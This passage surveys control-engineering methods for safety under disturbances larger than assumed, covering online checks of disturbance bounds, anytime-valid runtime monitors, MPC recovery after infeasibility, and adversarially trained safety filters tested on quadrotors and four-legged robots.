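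The simulations separate the effect of the disturbance estimate from the rest of the filter, but the hardware runs don't. The estimator's delay could explain the extra collisions on the tarpaulin, since the robot reached the first obstacle soon after it began to slip. Lin and colleagues list this delay among the causes of failure, along with disturbances that exceed the estimated bound. They also report that sensor delays and errors in the robot's estimated position can look like large disturbances, and that in crowded spaces the resulting bound can make the robot stall.

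## Detecting that the bound is wrong

Measurements during operation can also show that the assumed bound is too small. Suppose a car's certificate allows for pushes up to 1 m/s², but its motion implies a push of 1.5 m/s². The guarantee no longer applies, and the car should brake earlier than the certificate requires. Fisac and colleagues built such a check into the framework they first posted in 2017. To their knowledge, no earlier work on reachability had tested a computed guarantee while the machine was running.

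### Why one correct level is enough

An alarm helps only if the machine can still do something safe. The value function V can provide a safe option because it describes many certified sets. For any number α ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ α form one such set.

Wherever V = 5 m, the fallback policy has an action that keeps V from falling under every disturbance inside the bound. From such a state, the policy can keep the car at least 5 m from the wall forever. If V dropped to 4 m along the way, further disturbances inside the bound could reduce the clearance to 4 m, which contradicts the starting value.

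The set where V ≥ 5 m lies inside the set where V ≥ 0. The car's state changes continuously, so it can leave the inner set only by crossing that set's edge, where V is exactly 5 m. If the bound is correct everywhere on this edge and the fallback policy acts there, the car can't leave. Errors in the bound at states between the two edges then do no harm, because the car never reaches those states. Errors at states deeper inside the inner set may bring the car to the edge sooner, but they can't make it cross.

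For example, suppose the push is 1 m/s², the assumed bound, except on a steep stretch in the last 4 m before the wall, where it is 3 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s that begins full braking at the edge of the outer set, 12.5 m from the wall, enters the steep stretch at 5.7 m/s and hits the wall at 4 m/s. If it begins braking at the edge of the inner set, 17.5 m from the wall, it stops 5 m short of the wall, before reaching the steep stretch.

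The theorem assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, so it suits a slope or a steady fan better than a gust that can strike anywhere. The machine also needs data to test which level, if any, has a correct bound.

### The online check

The framework of Fisac and colleagues works as follows:

- It treats each residual in the acceleration as a noisy sample of the disturbance at the current state.
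- It fits a Gaussian process to these samples. For every state, this gives an expected disturbance and a standard deviation, which is small near the samples and large far from them.
- It sets the bound at each state to the range that contains the disturbance with a chosen probability. For 95%, this is the expected value plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.
- It computes V and the fallback policy for this bound.
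- As new residuals arrive, it updates the Gaussian process and calculates the probability λ that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound used for V. If λ falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even if V is still positive. When λ recovers, the task controller gets control back.

If the bound runs from d₋ to d₊, and the updated Gaussian process gives an expected disturbance m with standard deviation s, then

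λ = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the car's bound runs from −1 to 1 m/s², and new data give m = 0.8 and s = 0.2. Then λ is 84%. With a threshold of 90%, the car brakes even though the best estimate of the push is still inside the bound.

A threshold close to the original 95% makes the fallback policy intervene after minor deviations, while a lower one makes the disturbance more likely to exceed the bound before the fallback policy acts.

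This local check guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the fallback policy keeps V from falling at that moment. Fisac and colleagues also propose a global check, which calculates the probability that the bound is correct everywhere on at least one level set of V between zero and the current value. If the bound is correct there, the theorem guarantees safety for all time. But this calculation requires the joint probability that the bound holds at many states, and the numerical methods available could handle only about 25 states efficiently, so the flight tests used the local check.

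### The quadrotor and the fan

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors that were learning to follow a changing target height. The model treats the vehicle as a point that moves only up and down:

ẏ = w, ẇ = k_T u + k_0 − 9.8 + d.

Here y is the height, w the vertical speed and u the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The researchers found the constants k_T and k_0 by placing the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much each thrust command reduced the reading. The disturbance d covers everything else. The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m.

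In one quadrotor flight, the check detected a bound learned from too little data. The quadrotor began with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² and computed a new one after collecting 10 seconds of data, but the resulting certified set was too large. Soon after the quadrotor began using this set, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the new bound, and the fallback policy kept the quadrotor away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data gave a smaller certified set, and the check did not intervene again.

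The fan test used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's error in still air. The framework did not recompute the bound during this test. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor. The quadrotor's other controllers had to work harder to keep it level and in place, and this changed the vertical force in a way the model didn't include. The effect grew as the quadrotor descended.

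Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, λ fell when the quadrotor was near the floor, the fallback policy took over, and the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. The same thing happened when the target height led it towards the fan again.

Fisac and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the local check can work well beyond its theoretical guarantee. The flights show that it can prevent crashes that a robust filter alone allows. But the comparison shows only one flight with the check and one without, so it can't establish how often the check succeeds or how often it intervenes needlessly. The fan was also a favourable test, because its effect increased gradually towards the ground and the check could detect it before it reached full strength.

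### Shrinking the set or recomputing it

Avoiding the disturbed region keeps the quadrotor safe but may also prevent it from doing its task. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) call the retreat to a smaller level set "overly conservative" and use it only until a new certified set is ready. To compute that set faster, they split the model into parts that can be analysed separately, start from the old value function, and solve the problem on a coarse grid before refining it.

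For a drone model with ten state variables, an update took about 3.1 hours with splitting alone. Starting from the old value function reduced this to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to 2 minutes. In a simulation where the computer also had to run the drone, updates took 3.4 minutes on average.

Another simulation repeated the fan test with a model of two state variables. The assumed bound was ±0.3 m/s², but the wind accelerated the drone by up to 3 m/s² on average near the ground. The drone retreated to a smaller set until the update finished, then returned to low heights. The retreat was unnecessary because the wind blew upwards and helped keep the drone off the ground. Noise in the disturbance measurements also caused some retreats when there was no wind.

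The criticism is therefore fair, but faster computation removes only part of the delay. In the fan simulation, the new method computed the update in 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43, but the drone waited almost as long as before because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time. The quadrotor flight with 10 seconds of data also shows that a set computed too early can be too large, so a machine still needs somewhere safe to wait while it collects data and recomputes its certified set.

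### What the check cannot prevent

The local check needs data collected in or near the region where the bound is wrong. In the fan test, the quadrotor had to enter the edge of the airflow before λ could fall, because data from still air could not reveal the airflow.

Fisac and colleagues calculate how long the bound is guaranteed to stay correct if the disturbance changes at a limited rate from state to state. Suppose the push on a car is 0.5 m/s² below the bound and can grow by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of road. At 10 m/s, the push needs at least half a second to reach the bound. But slowing at 4 m/s², the car needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so the push can exceed the bound before the car stops even if the check finds no problem when braking begins.

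The fallback policy also comes from the model that the check has just found to be wrong. For the quadrotor, the policy steers towards states with a higher V, which lie near the middle of the room. This took the quadrotor away from a fan on the floor, but would have taken it into the strongest airflow if that had been at mid-height.

Some disturbances act too fast for any check to help. If a car is already braking fully 12.5 m from the wall when something hits it from behind, even an immediate alarm makes no difference, because the fallback policy is already in use. A steady disturbance may also leave little time. Suppose a car is travelling at a constant 10 m/s, and a slope that pushes it forward at 2 m/s² begins 20 m before the wall. The car needs 16.7 m to stop on the slope, so it must begin braking within a third of a second of reaching it.

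### The false-alarm problem

Reacting to every unusual residual gives a quick alarm but also frequent false alarms. A common rule raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If the residuals follow a bell curve, this happens by chance in 0.27% of samples, or about once in 370. At 100 independent samples per second, the rule gives a false alarm every 3.7 seconds on average.

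Raising the limit to 4.7 standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one an hour but makes the rule very slow. If the disturbance rises permanently by one standard deviation, a residual exceeds the new limit only about once every 90 seconds. The average of 100 residuals has a standard deviation only a tenth as large, so it shows the same rise clearly after a second. A good monitor must therefore accumulate evidence from many samples.

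A fixed average still gives false alarms eventually if the monitor runs for long enough. Several monitors published in 2026 avoid this with a method called testing by betting, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose noise makes the measured push on the car exceed the bound in at most 1% of steps while the true push stays inside it, whatever happened in earlier steps. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 5.95 after a step in which the measured push exceeds the bound and by 0.95 after any other step. If the bound is correct, the average factor is at most

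0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 1.

The score therefore can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts.

At the start of a run, two excesses in a row trigger an alarm, because they raise the score to 5.95², or about 35. After 100 steps without an excess, the score has fallen to 0.006, so an alarm requires five in a row. The choice of factors affects the detection delay but not the false-alarm limit.

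### How quickly these monitors detect an error

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a system's behaviour lies inside the range its model allows. In the paper's example, a robot moves left or right along a row of cells, and the model assumes each move succeeds with a probability of 65% to 85%. Wind raises the true probability to 95% for moves right and lowers it to 55% for moves left.

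For moves to the right, the score could be multiplied by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. The average factor is at most 0.995 for every success probability the model allows. Under the true probability, the score typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. Even with no failures, reaching 20 would take 32 moves.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for this kind of problem, for any monitor with a false-alarm limit there is a betting monitor with the same limit that never raises its alarm later than the original. Their design averages over many ways of setting the factors, and detected errors faster than earlier monitors in experiments with 23 simulated environments. However, the theory assumes a finite number of possible observations, so an engineer would have to divide a continuous disturbance such as wind into categories.

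*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the certificate instead of the disturbance bound. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the state whose expected value must fall by a required amount, or at least not rise, at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when the measured changes in this function give enough evidence that this condition is violated. A disturbance outside the bound need not cause an alarm if the condition still holds, as it does under the helpful wind in the drone simulation.

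To stay sensitive after long calm periods, the monitor can hold back part of its starting score and use it for fresh tests later. One version gives more weight to earlier measurements from nearby states. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, this version gave the following results in 50 simulated runs of each case:

| Change to the simulated system | Runs with an alarm | Median delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
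| Building with 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building with 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks with a burst probability of 35% | 0 | – |
| Tanks with a burst probability of 45% | 34 | 28,507 |
| Feedback controller weakened by 5% | 16 | – |
| Feedback controller weakened by 20% | 50 | 2,264 |

Versions that ignored location detected none of the building and tank errors in the table. In these systems, the certificate's condition fails only in some regions and holds on average over a whole run, so combining measurements from all regions masks the failure.

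These delays are acceptable for a slowly changing system, but not for a car near a wall. At 100 observations a second, the shortest median delay in the table is 7.3 seconds, and a car at 10 m/s travels 73 m in that time. Small errors take much longer to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of observations needed. This limit grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so halving the violation quadruples it.

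A designer can get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, calculate this trade-off for an alarm threshold that starts low and rises during the run. Over a 400-step run, a threshold that rises from 7.4 to 20 increases the limit on the false-alarm probability from 5% to about 14%. Cao and colleagues also prove that a threshold schedule fixed in advance cannot guarantee the 5% limit in every case if it goes below 20 at any step.

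The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, because the score restarts with each run. A robot that makes 100 runs a day could therefore have five false alarms a day on average with a 5% limit. The monitor also doesn't predict collisions, so a robot can move towards danger without an alarm if its behaviour remains consistent with the certificate. In tests with a learned policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions, adding a predefined intervention after each alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitor and the barrier calculation took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

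*Dual Stress* (2026) tests whether an alarm leaves enough time to act. The alarms come from a safety monitor for robots that navigate with MPC, though this monitor doesn't test a disturbance bound. The researchers repeated 85 simulated collisions, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. This prevented 82 of them, so the alarms usually came early enough for braking to work. But the researchers have not yet tested the same braking at moments without an alarm, so the result doesn't show how much the timing of the alarms contributed.

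### Using the same evidence to relax a bound

A designer who is unsure of the bound can start with a very cautious one and relax it as evidence accumulates. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) does this for the margin that a CBF filter keeps for disturbances. After each step, the method measures how far h is below the model's prediction. For each smaller margin, it then tests the hypothesis that this shortfall exceeds the margin with probability at least, say, 10%.

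In one example, the score for a candidate margin is multiplied by 1.05 after a step in which the loss stays within the margin and by 0.55 after any other step. The candidate is certified when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 consecutive steps within the margin. A stricter requirement takes longer. To show that the loss exceeds the margin in fewer than 0.1% of steps, this kind of test needs about 3,000 steps, all within the margin.

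Such a certificate concerns only the past, so the filter also relies on a known limit on how much the risk can have increased since the test. It uses the smaller margin only while that limit is low enough, and otherwise returns to the original margin. In a simulated maze, the variant that reduced the margin most used 52% of the original margin on average and finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. It never broke the limit on the risk at a single step, while two other methods, which control only the long-run average of excesses, broke it in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

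However, these tests allowed up to a 30% risk of violating the barrier condition at each step. Over ten steps, the guaranteed chance of avoiding any violation falls below 3%, which is far too weak for a car near a wall. The method also assumes that the original margin is valid, so it can make a cautious filter less restrictive but offers no protection if the largest margin is too small.

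## Recovering after leaving the certified set

A single large disturbance can carry a machine out of its certified set before any monitor raises an alarm. In robust MPC, the controller may then have no command to send, because its optimisation problem has a solution only from a set of states called the feasible set. Leeman and colleagues' proof that the machine stays in this set holds only if every disturbance is within the bound.

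Proofs that the controller can always find a safe plan usually reuse the previous plan. The controller has already carried out that plan's first step, so it drops the step and adds a safe action at the end. This gives a valid new plan if the machine is where the old plan allowed it to be. A disturbance larger than the assumed bound can push the machine elsewhere, and the optimiser may then find no valid plan.

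For the braking car with a disturbance bound of 1 m/s², a car moving at 10 m/s must be at least 12.5 m from the wall to be in the feasible set. If an unexpected push leaves it only 12 m away at that speed, no plan is safe against every permitted push, so a strict planner returns no plan. Full braking is still the right command, and without further pushes it would stop the car 2 m short of the wall.

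Gaussian disturbances can exceed any finite bound, so *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) assumes that disturbances lie in a bounded set.

### One disturbance above the bound

Suppose a medicine store should stay within 1 degree of its target temperature, and x(k) is its deviation from the target at step k:

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k).

Each step removes 20% of the deviation x. The designer assumes the disturbance w, such as heat from an open door, never exceeds 0.2 degrees in either direction. From x = 1, the largest permitted disturbance gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the temperature stays within its limits.

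A disturbance of 0.5 then arrives when x = 1 and raises the deviation to 1.3. A planner that requires every state to be within 1 degree has no solution, because the measured state already breaks the constraint. What happens next depends on the later disturbances:

| Steps after the large disturbance | Deviation with no further disturbance | Deviation with w held at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
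| 1 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| Total violation over all steps | 0.34 | 1.5 |

Without further disturbances, the temperature is back within its limits after two steps. With w held at 0.2, it only approaches the limit, even though 0.2 is within the bound. With w held at 0.15, it returns in four steps.

At each step, the violation is at most the excess (the part of the new disturbance above 0.2) plus 0.8 times the previous violation. Adding this up over all steps shows that the total violation is at most five times the total excess. Here the total excess is 0.3, which gives the 1.5 in the table.

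### Adding slack to the constraints

Engineers usually handle infeasibility by softening the constraints with slack variables, as Lin and colleagues did in their filter. For the medicine store, |x| ≤ 1 becomes |x| ≤ 1 + s, and from x = 1.3 a slack of 0.3 makes the problem solvable. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) adds slack in this way to the output constraints of a controller that plans from recorded data, and proves that the planning problem then has a solution for any measurements.

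However, solving the optimisation problem doesn't guarantee recovery. Plans must usually end in a safe region called the terminal set. If this requirement stays strict, a large disturbance can leave the machine too far away to reach the terminal set within the planning horizon, even if the other constraints are softened. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, warn that softening the terminal set carelessly can make the controlled system unstable.

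Even with slack on every constraint, the machine may not return to the feasible set. Suppose the best plan breaks a constraint by 10 cm three steps from now. One step later, the rest of that plan still breaks it by 10 cm, and a new plan may be no better, so the total slack can stay the same from one step to the next.

### Steering back to the feasible set

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, change the softened problem so that the total slack must fall. They start from a safety filter that looks for a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the task controller's. Their version first calculates the smallest total slack that any plan needs, and then chooses the closest command that keeps to the calculated slacks. Two changes make the total fall:

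- The constraints become stricter along the plan, say by 1 cm per step. A 10 cm violation three steps ahead then needs 13 cm of slack. One step later it is only two steps ahead and needs 12 cm.
- The plan may end outside the terminal set. A CBF measures how far outside it ends, and this also counts as slack, with a large weight. Some available command can always reduce this amount, as long as the plan ends in the region where the CBF is valid.

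The smallest weighted total is

h_PB(x) = min (α_f ξ_N + Σ‖ξ_i‖),

where ξ_i is the slack i steps ahead, the sum runs over all steps before the last, ξ_N is the slack at the end of the plan, and α_f is its weight. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if α_f is large enough, h_PB is itself a CBF, though with the opposite sign convention, as it is zero in the safe set and positive outside. The filter can therefore reduce h_PB at every step and bring the state towards the set where no slack is needed. This set lies inside the original feasible set, so the original planner works again there.

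For the medicine store, a three-step plan with limits that tighten by 0.02 degrees per step initially needs a total slack of 0.36. The slack needed falls to 0.04 after one undisturbed step and to zero after two.

The theorem applies only to states from which some plan needs a small enough weighted slack. It also assumes that the model is exact during the recovery, so it doesn't cover a second large disturbance or even a steady small one. It guarantees that the state approaches the safe set, but doesn't bound how long this takes.

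A small terminal set makes the filter more restrictive, but a longer planning horizon can compensate, according to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024). For linear systems with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns a precomputed safe set into a filter that also guarantees recovery in the long run. According to the paper, ordinary filters based on such sets do not guarantee this.

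### Planning from a nearby state

Köhler and Zeilinger keep the constraints strict and relax the starting point instead. If no plan exists from the measured state x, the planner pretends that the machine is at a nearby state x̄, makes a plan from there, and applies the first command to the real machine. It solves

min J_N(x̄, u) + λV_δ(x, x̄) over x̄ and u.

Every state predicted from x̄ must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie in the terminal set. J_N is the usual cost of the planned commands u, V_δ measures the distance between the real state x and the assumed state x̄, and λ is a weight. The problem always has a solution because x̄ can be set to the target state. With a large λ, the planner chooses x̄ almost equal to x whenever x is feasible, so normal operation hardly changes.

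V_δ must shrink whenever two copies of the system receive the same commands, whatever those commands are. Suppose the medicine store also has a cooling command u:

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

Then V_δ = (x − x̄)² works. When the real state is x = 1.3, a planner with a large λ plans from x̄ = 1 instead. Both states receive the same u, so without a disturbance the gap between them falls from 0.3 to 0.24 after one step. The state x̄ can continue along a plan that satisfies the constraints, and the real state moves closer to x̄.

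If the costs and V_δ are quadratic or have suitable quadratic bounds, the violations over any T steps satisfy

Σ dist(x(k), X)² ≤ c₁ dist(x(0), X_N)² + c₂/λ + c₃ Σ‖w(k)‖².

X is the constraint set, X_N is the feasible set of the ordinary planner, and dist is the distance to a set, which is zero inside it. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ don't depend on λ or on the disturbances. Köhler and Zeilinger also prove input-to-state stability, which resembles ISSf but limits the distance from the target rather than from the safe set.

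The inequality holds for disturbances of any size. However, its last term, a quadratic measure of the disturbances, includes small ones that cause no violation. Over a year, the limit can therefore become very large even if the temperature never leaves its permitted range. Köhler and Zeilinger call the result "largely qualitative", because useful values for the limit are hard to calculate.

### Systems that don't settle by themselves

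The main theorem requires a system that settles without help from the controller. To see why, consider

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where u must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 2.5, the strongest command can only hold x where it is. If a disturbance takes x any higher, it keeps growing whatever the controller does.

The braking car doesn't meet the requirement either. If two cars brake identically but their initial speeds differ by 1 m/s, they move another metre apart every second, so no suitable V_δ exists. The quadrotor model from the fan test has the same structure.

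For systems like these, Köhler and Zeilinger temporarily let the command exceed its limits. An extra feedback law drives the real state towards the pretended state, and the sum on the left of the inequality also includes violations of the command limits. This makes sense if the limits exist for comfort or to reduce wear, but not if they are physical, as with brakes that are already fully on and can't provide more force.

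### Combining recovery with a robust guarantee

The basic method makes no allowance for disturbances in advance, so even a small one can cause a violation. In Appendix B, Köhler and Zeilinger combine it with robust MPC. The designer chooses a disturbance bound w̄ and tightens the constraints as usual. The planner may then pretend to be anywhere within a distance δ̄ of the real state at no cost, and pays a penalty only beyond that:

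min J_N(x̄, u) + λs², with √V_δ(x, x̄) ≤ δ̄ + s and s ≥ 0.

The allowance δ̄ is large enough that disturbances within the bound w̄ can't push the gap beyond it. For the medicine store, δ̄ is w̄/(1 − 0.8), or five times the bound. If w̄ is 0.1, the planned deviation must stay within 0.5 degrees. If w̄ is 0.2, the allowance takes up the whole permitted range, leaving no room for any planned deviation.

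The limit on violations now counts only the part of each disturbance above w̄. If the machine starts in the feasible set and no disturbance exceeds w̄, only a term proportional to 1/λ remains, which the designer can make as small as desired by increasing λ. This guarantee is slightly weaker than that of standard robust MPC, which permits no violation under these conditions, but the planner still works after a disturbance that exceeds w̄.

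### Comparisons with softened planners

Köhler and Zeilinger compared the basic method with three softened planners on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. There were no disturbances, but a distant starting state poses the same problem as a large one. The table shows the cost of each run relative to their method, with starting distances relative to the edge of the ordinary feasible set:

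| Planner | Start at the edge | Start 1.52 times as far | Start 4 times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed starting state | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slack, strict terminal set | 100% | no solution | no solution |
| Slack, partly relaxed terminal set | 100% | 102.4% | no solution |
| Slack, no terminal set | 116.2% | 109.0% | 96.7% |

The planner with a strict terminal set lost feasibility 2% beyond the edge. The planner without a terminal set always found a solution, but it needed a much larger penalty on the plan's final state, which made it perform worse near the target.

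A lower-cost path isn't necessarily safer. From the middle starting point, the two softened planners that found a solution had 5–8% less constraint violation than the new method, because they minimise violations directly. The new method was faster than the softened planners, averaging 4.0 milliseconds per step compared with their 6.9 to 10.8, but slightly slower than an ordinary planner, which took 3.7.

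Another simulation involved controlling the water levels in four connected tanks. After 50 steps without disturbances, random disturbances grew until step 350 and then faded away by step 650. The ordinary planner soon could not find a solution. A planner with soft constraints but a strict terminal condition lasted longer but also failed. The new method always found a command, although the water levels fluctuated and went outside their limits.

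These results support the claim about feasibility, but tanks are an easy test for the method because they settle by themselves. The simulation also stopped each planner when it failed, whereas a real installation would switch to an emergency rule, so the simulation doesn't show how much better the new method is than an ordinary planner with a good emergency rule.

### Choosing which limit to break

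A planner with slack on all its constraints may break a more important one to satisfy a less important one. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) rank the constraints in advance. In their example, a car must never hit a pedestrian, but it may brake more sharply than its passengers would like.

The planner initially assumes that the pedestrian will not come closer than predicted. If this is wrong, it searches for a plan that still avoids the pedestrian and relaxes only the limit on jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. If none exists, it also relaxes the limit on braking. Neural networks estimate which relaxation is enough and how large it must be, because solving the exact problem takes longer.

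In a simulation, the pedestrian was suddenly 1 m closer than predicted. Relaxing the jerk limit was not enough, so the planner also relaxed the braking limit. About a second later, relaxing the jerk limit was enough again, and the car stopped in time. A planner with well-chosen penalties on its slack variables gave similar results. However, Quan and colleagues point out that penalties can't guarantee a strict order of priority, and that choosing them becomes harder with more constraints.

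The braking car could keep a reserve by planning with gentler braking for comfort and braking fully only when the push exceeds the bound. As before, it would need more road to stop.

This method's proof still requires the change in the pedestrian's predicted position and the networks' errors to stay within known limits. If the change is too large, the algorithm reports a failure and stops, which leaves the car without a command in the most dangerous case.

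### Limiting how often violations happen

For some constraints, the designer can accept violations if they are rare enough. Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, give the example of a European standard that permits indoor temperatures outside the comfort range for 5% of the time. Their controller keeps a score a(k) and updates it at each step:

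a(k) = a(k−1) + η(α − v(k)).

Here α is the permitted violation rate, v(k) is 1 if the constraint is violated and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the score rises by 0.005 after a step without a violation and falls by 0.095 after a violation. A lower score makes the controller plan for a larger set of disturbances. If the score falls close to a chosen floor, the controller must choose a command that prevents a violation at the next step for every disturbance in a large outer set W.

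Adding up the updates over t steps shows that the average violation rate is exactly

α + (a(0) − a(t))/(ηt).

The score can't fall below a fixed floor, so any excess of the rate over α shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the score starts at or below that floor, the rate never exceeds α. Both results hold even if the designer doesn't know how likely each disturbance is and the smaller disturbance sets used in planning are wrong.

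In a 1,000-step simulation with a permitted violation rate of 20%, the version with the long-run guarantee violated the constraints in 19.6% of steps. Its cost was about a seventh that of a robust planner, which had no violations. In 30 further runs with errors in the model, the violation rates also stayed within their limits.

The theorem still requires W to contain every disturbance. For the runs with model errors, Shi and Jones set W at 1.5 times the largest recorded error and then checked that no disturbance had exceeded it, so these runs did not test disturbances outside W. However, the designer can choose a very cautious W, because the controller rarely needs to plan for all of it.

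The score also ignores the size of a violation, so 0.1 degrees above the limit counts as much as 5 degrees.

### When the first violation is a collision

A limit on total or average violation is of little use if the first violation is a collision. When a car hits a wall, its equations of motion no longer apply, so how far the simulated car passes through the wall has no practical meaning. Köhler and Zeilinger acknowledge that their approach gives up guaranteed constraint satisfaction, and they consider robust MPC particularly suitable where violations are intolerable.

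Recovery is a safety property if the harm depends on the size and duration of the violation, and the machine still behaves as modelled outside its limits. The medicine store is an example if brief warmth does little damage to the medicine. Shi and Jones also mention fatigue in wind turbines, where damage accumulates over time. The same mathematics applies to indoor comfort, but that is rarely a safety matter.

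A designer can also make recovery useful by placing the limit well before the point of danger. In the earlier truck simulation, the truck came closer than its safe distance under an ordinary CBF controller but did not crash. With such a margin, the largest violation matters more than the total. If the medicine spoils only at 1.5 degrees from the target, the limit leaves a buffer of 0.5 degrees. That is enough for a single disturbance that exceeds the bound by 0.5 degrees, or for a steady excess of 0.1 degrees, which gradually raises the violation to 0.5 degrees.

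Köhler and Zeilinger's inequality also limits the largest violation, because no single squared violation can exceed the sum. But a designer can use this limit to choose a buffer only if they know the constants and the limit is small enough.

Recovery is sometimes possible even with a wall ahead, because the car can leave the certified set without hitting the wall. If the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, brakes fully and is not pushed again, it returns to the certified set after about 0.2 seconds, and its original guarantee applies again. If a push of 1 m/s² continues the whole time it brakes, the car never returns and hits the wall at 2 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter is designed for this kind of recovery, since it steers the system toward the feasible set. They point out that softened MPC usually steers toward the task's target instead, which can prolong a violation.

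## Training and testing robots against strong pushes

Recovery is hardest to guarantee for machines that can fall over. Computing a certified set on a grid is practical for systems with up to five or six state variables, but a four-legged robot has 36, which describe the position and tilt of its body, the angles of its 12 leg joints, and how fast all of these change. Engineers therefore train safety policies for such robots in simulation, against an opponent that pushes them. This training doesn't prove that a robot is safe, so most of the evidence comes from tests, often with a person pulling the robot by a rope.

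### Training against an adversary

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced a training method called ISAACS in 2023. It approximates the game behind HJ reachability with three neural networks that learn together:

- The fallback policy chooses motor commands and tries to keep the robot safe.
- The adversary chooses a disturbance up to a fixed limit and tries to make the robot fail.
- The critic predicts the outcome of the game, like the value V.

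Each player may learn to beat only the latest version of the other, so the method can keep a list of strong earlier versions as opponents. The adversary that So and colleagues trained for the filter they tested with a quadruped and a drone was similar, but it tried to use as little total effort as possible.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, extended ISAACS and tested it on two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. The simulated adversary could push or pull the robot's torso in any direction with up to 50 N. The robot lost if any part except its feet touched the ground. To win, it had to reach a low, almost motionless stance that a simple controller could hold. The score of a game is

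max_τ min{ℓ(x_τ), min_{s≤τ} g(x_s)},

where g is negative once the robot has fallen and ℓ is nonnegative in the low stance. The score is therefore nonnegative only if the robot reaches the stance without falling first.

The requirement to reach a stance proved important. A policy that ISAACS had trained only to avoid falling overreacted on the real S40 and flipped it over before anyone pulled the rope.

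### Checking commands by simulated play

A filter can switch to the fallback policy whenever the critic's predicted score is too low. Nguyen and colleagues found that the critic was often unreliable or too cautious, so their gameplay filter simulates the next three seconds instead. The simulated robot briefly follows the task controller and then the fallback policy, while the adversary pushes it throughout. If the robot reaches the low stance without falling, the filter lets the task controller continue; otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy. On the real robots, a separate computer ran this check about 3.5 times a second.

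If the simulated robot falls and the simulator is accurate, the filter has found a permitted series of pushes that makes the plan fail. If the robot survives, the adversary may have missed such a series, and the filter may intervene too late, as can happen with So and colleagues' learned value.

Nguyen and colleagues have not proved that training finds the worst adversary. They warn against relying on the filter alone in a system where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

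### Tugging tests

Nguyen and colleagues had the robots walk to a goal while a person pulled on a rope attached to the torso. A gauge recorded the force. They ran ten trials with each controller:

| Robot and controller | Runs without a fall | Highest peak force in a run without a fall (N) | Lowest peak force in a run with a fall (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, gameplay filter | 7 | 70.5 | 52.7 |
| S40, critic filter | 4 | 80.9 | 40.0 |
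| S40, no filter | 0 | – | 41.4 |
| Go2, gameplay filter | 8 | 215 | 104.4 |
| Go2, manufacturer's controller | 7 | 134.7 | 94.3 |
| Go2, no filter | 0 | – | 15.3 |

With the gameplay filter, the S40 withstood 53 of 56 separate tugs, including 33 of the 35 that peaked at about 55 N or less. The Go2 stayed up in all five runs in which the tugs did not exceed the 50 N training limit.

Peak force alone doesn't determine whether a robot falls. The S40 survived a run with a peak of 70.5 N but fell in another that peaked at 52.7 N, only 5% above the training limit. The Go2 survived 215 N but fell in another run at about half that force.

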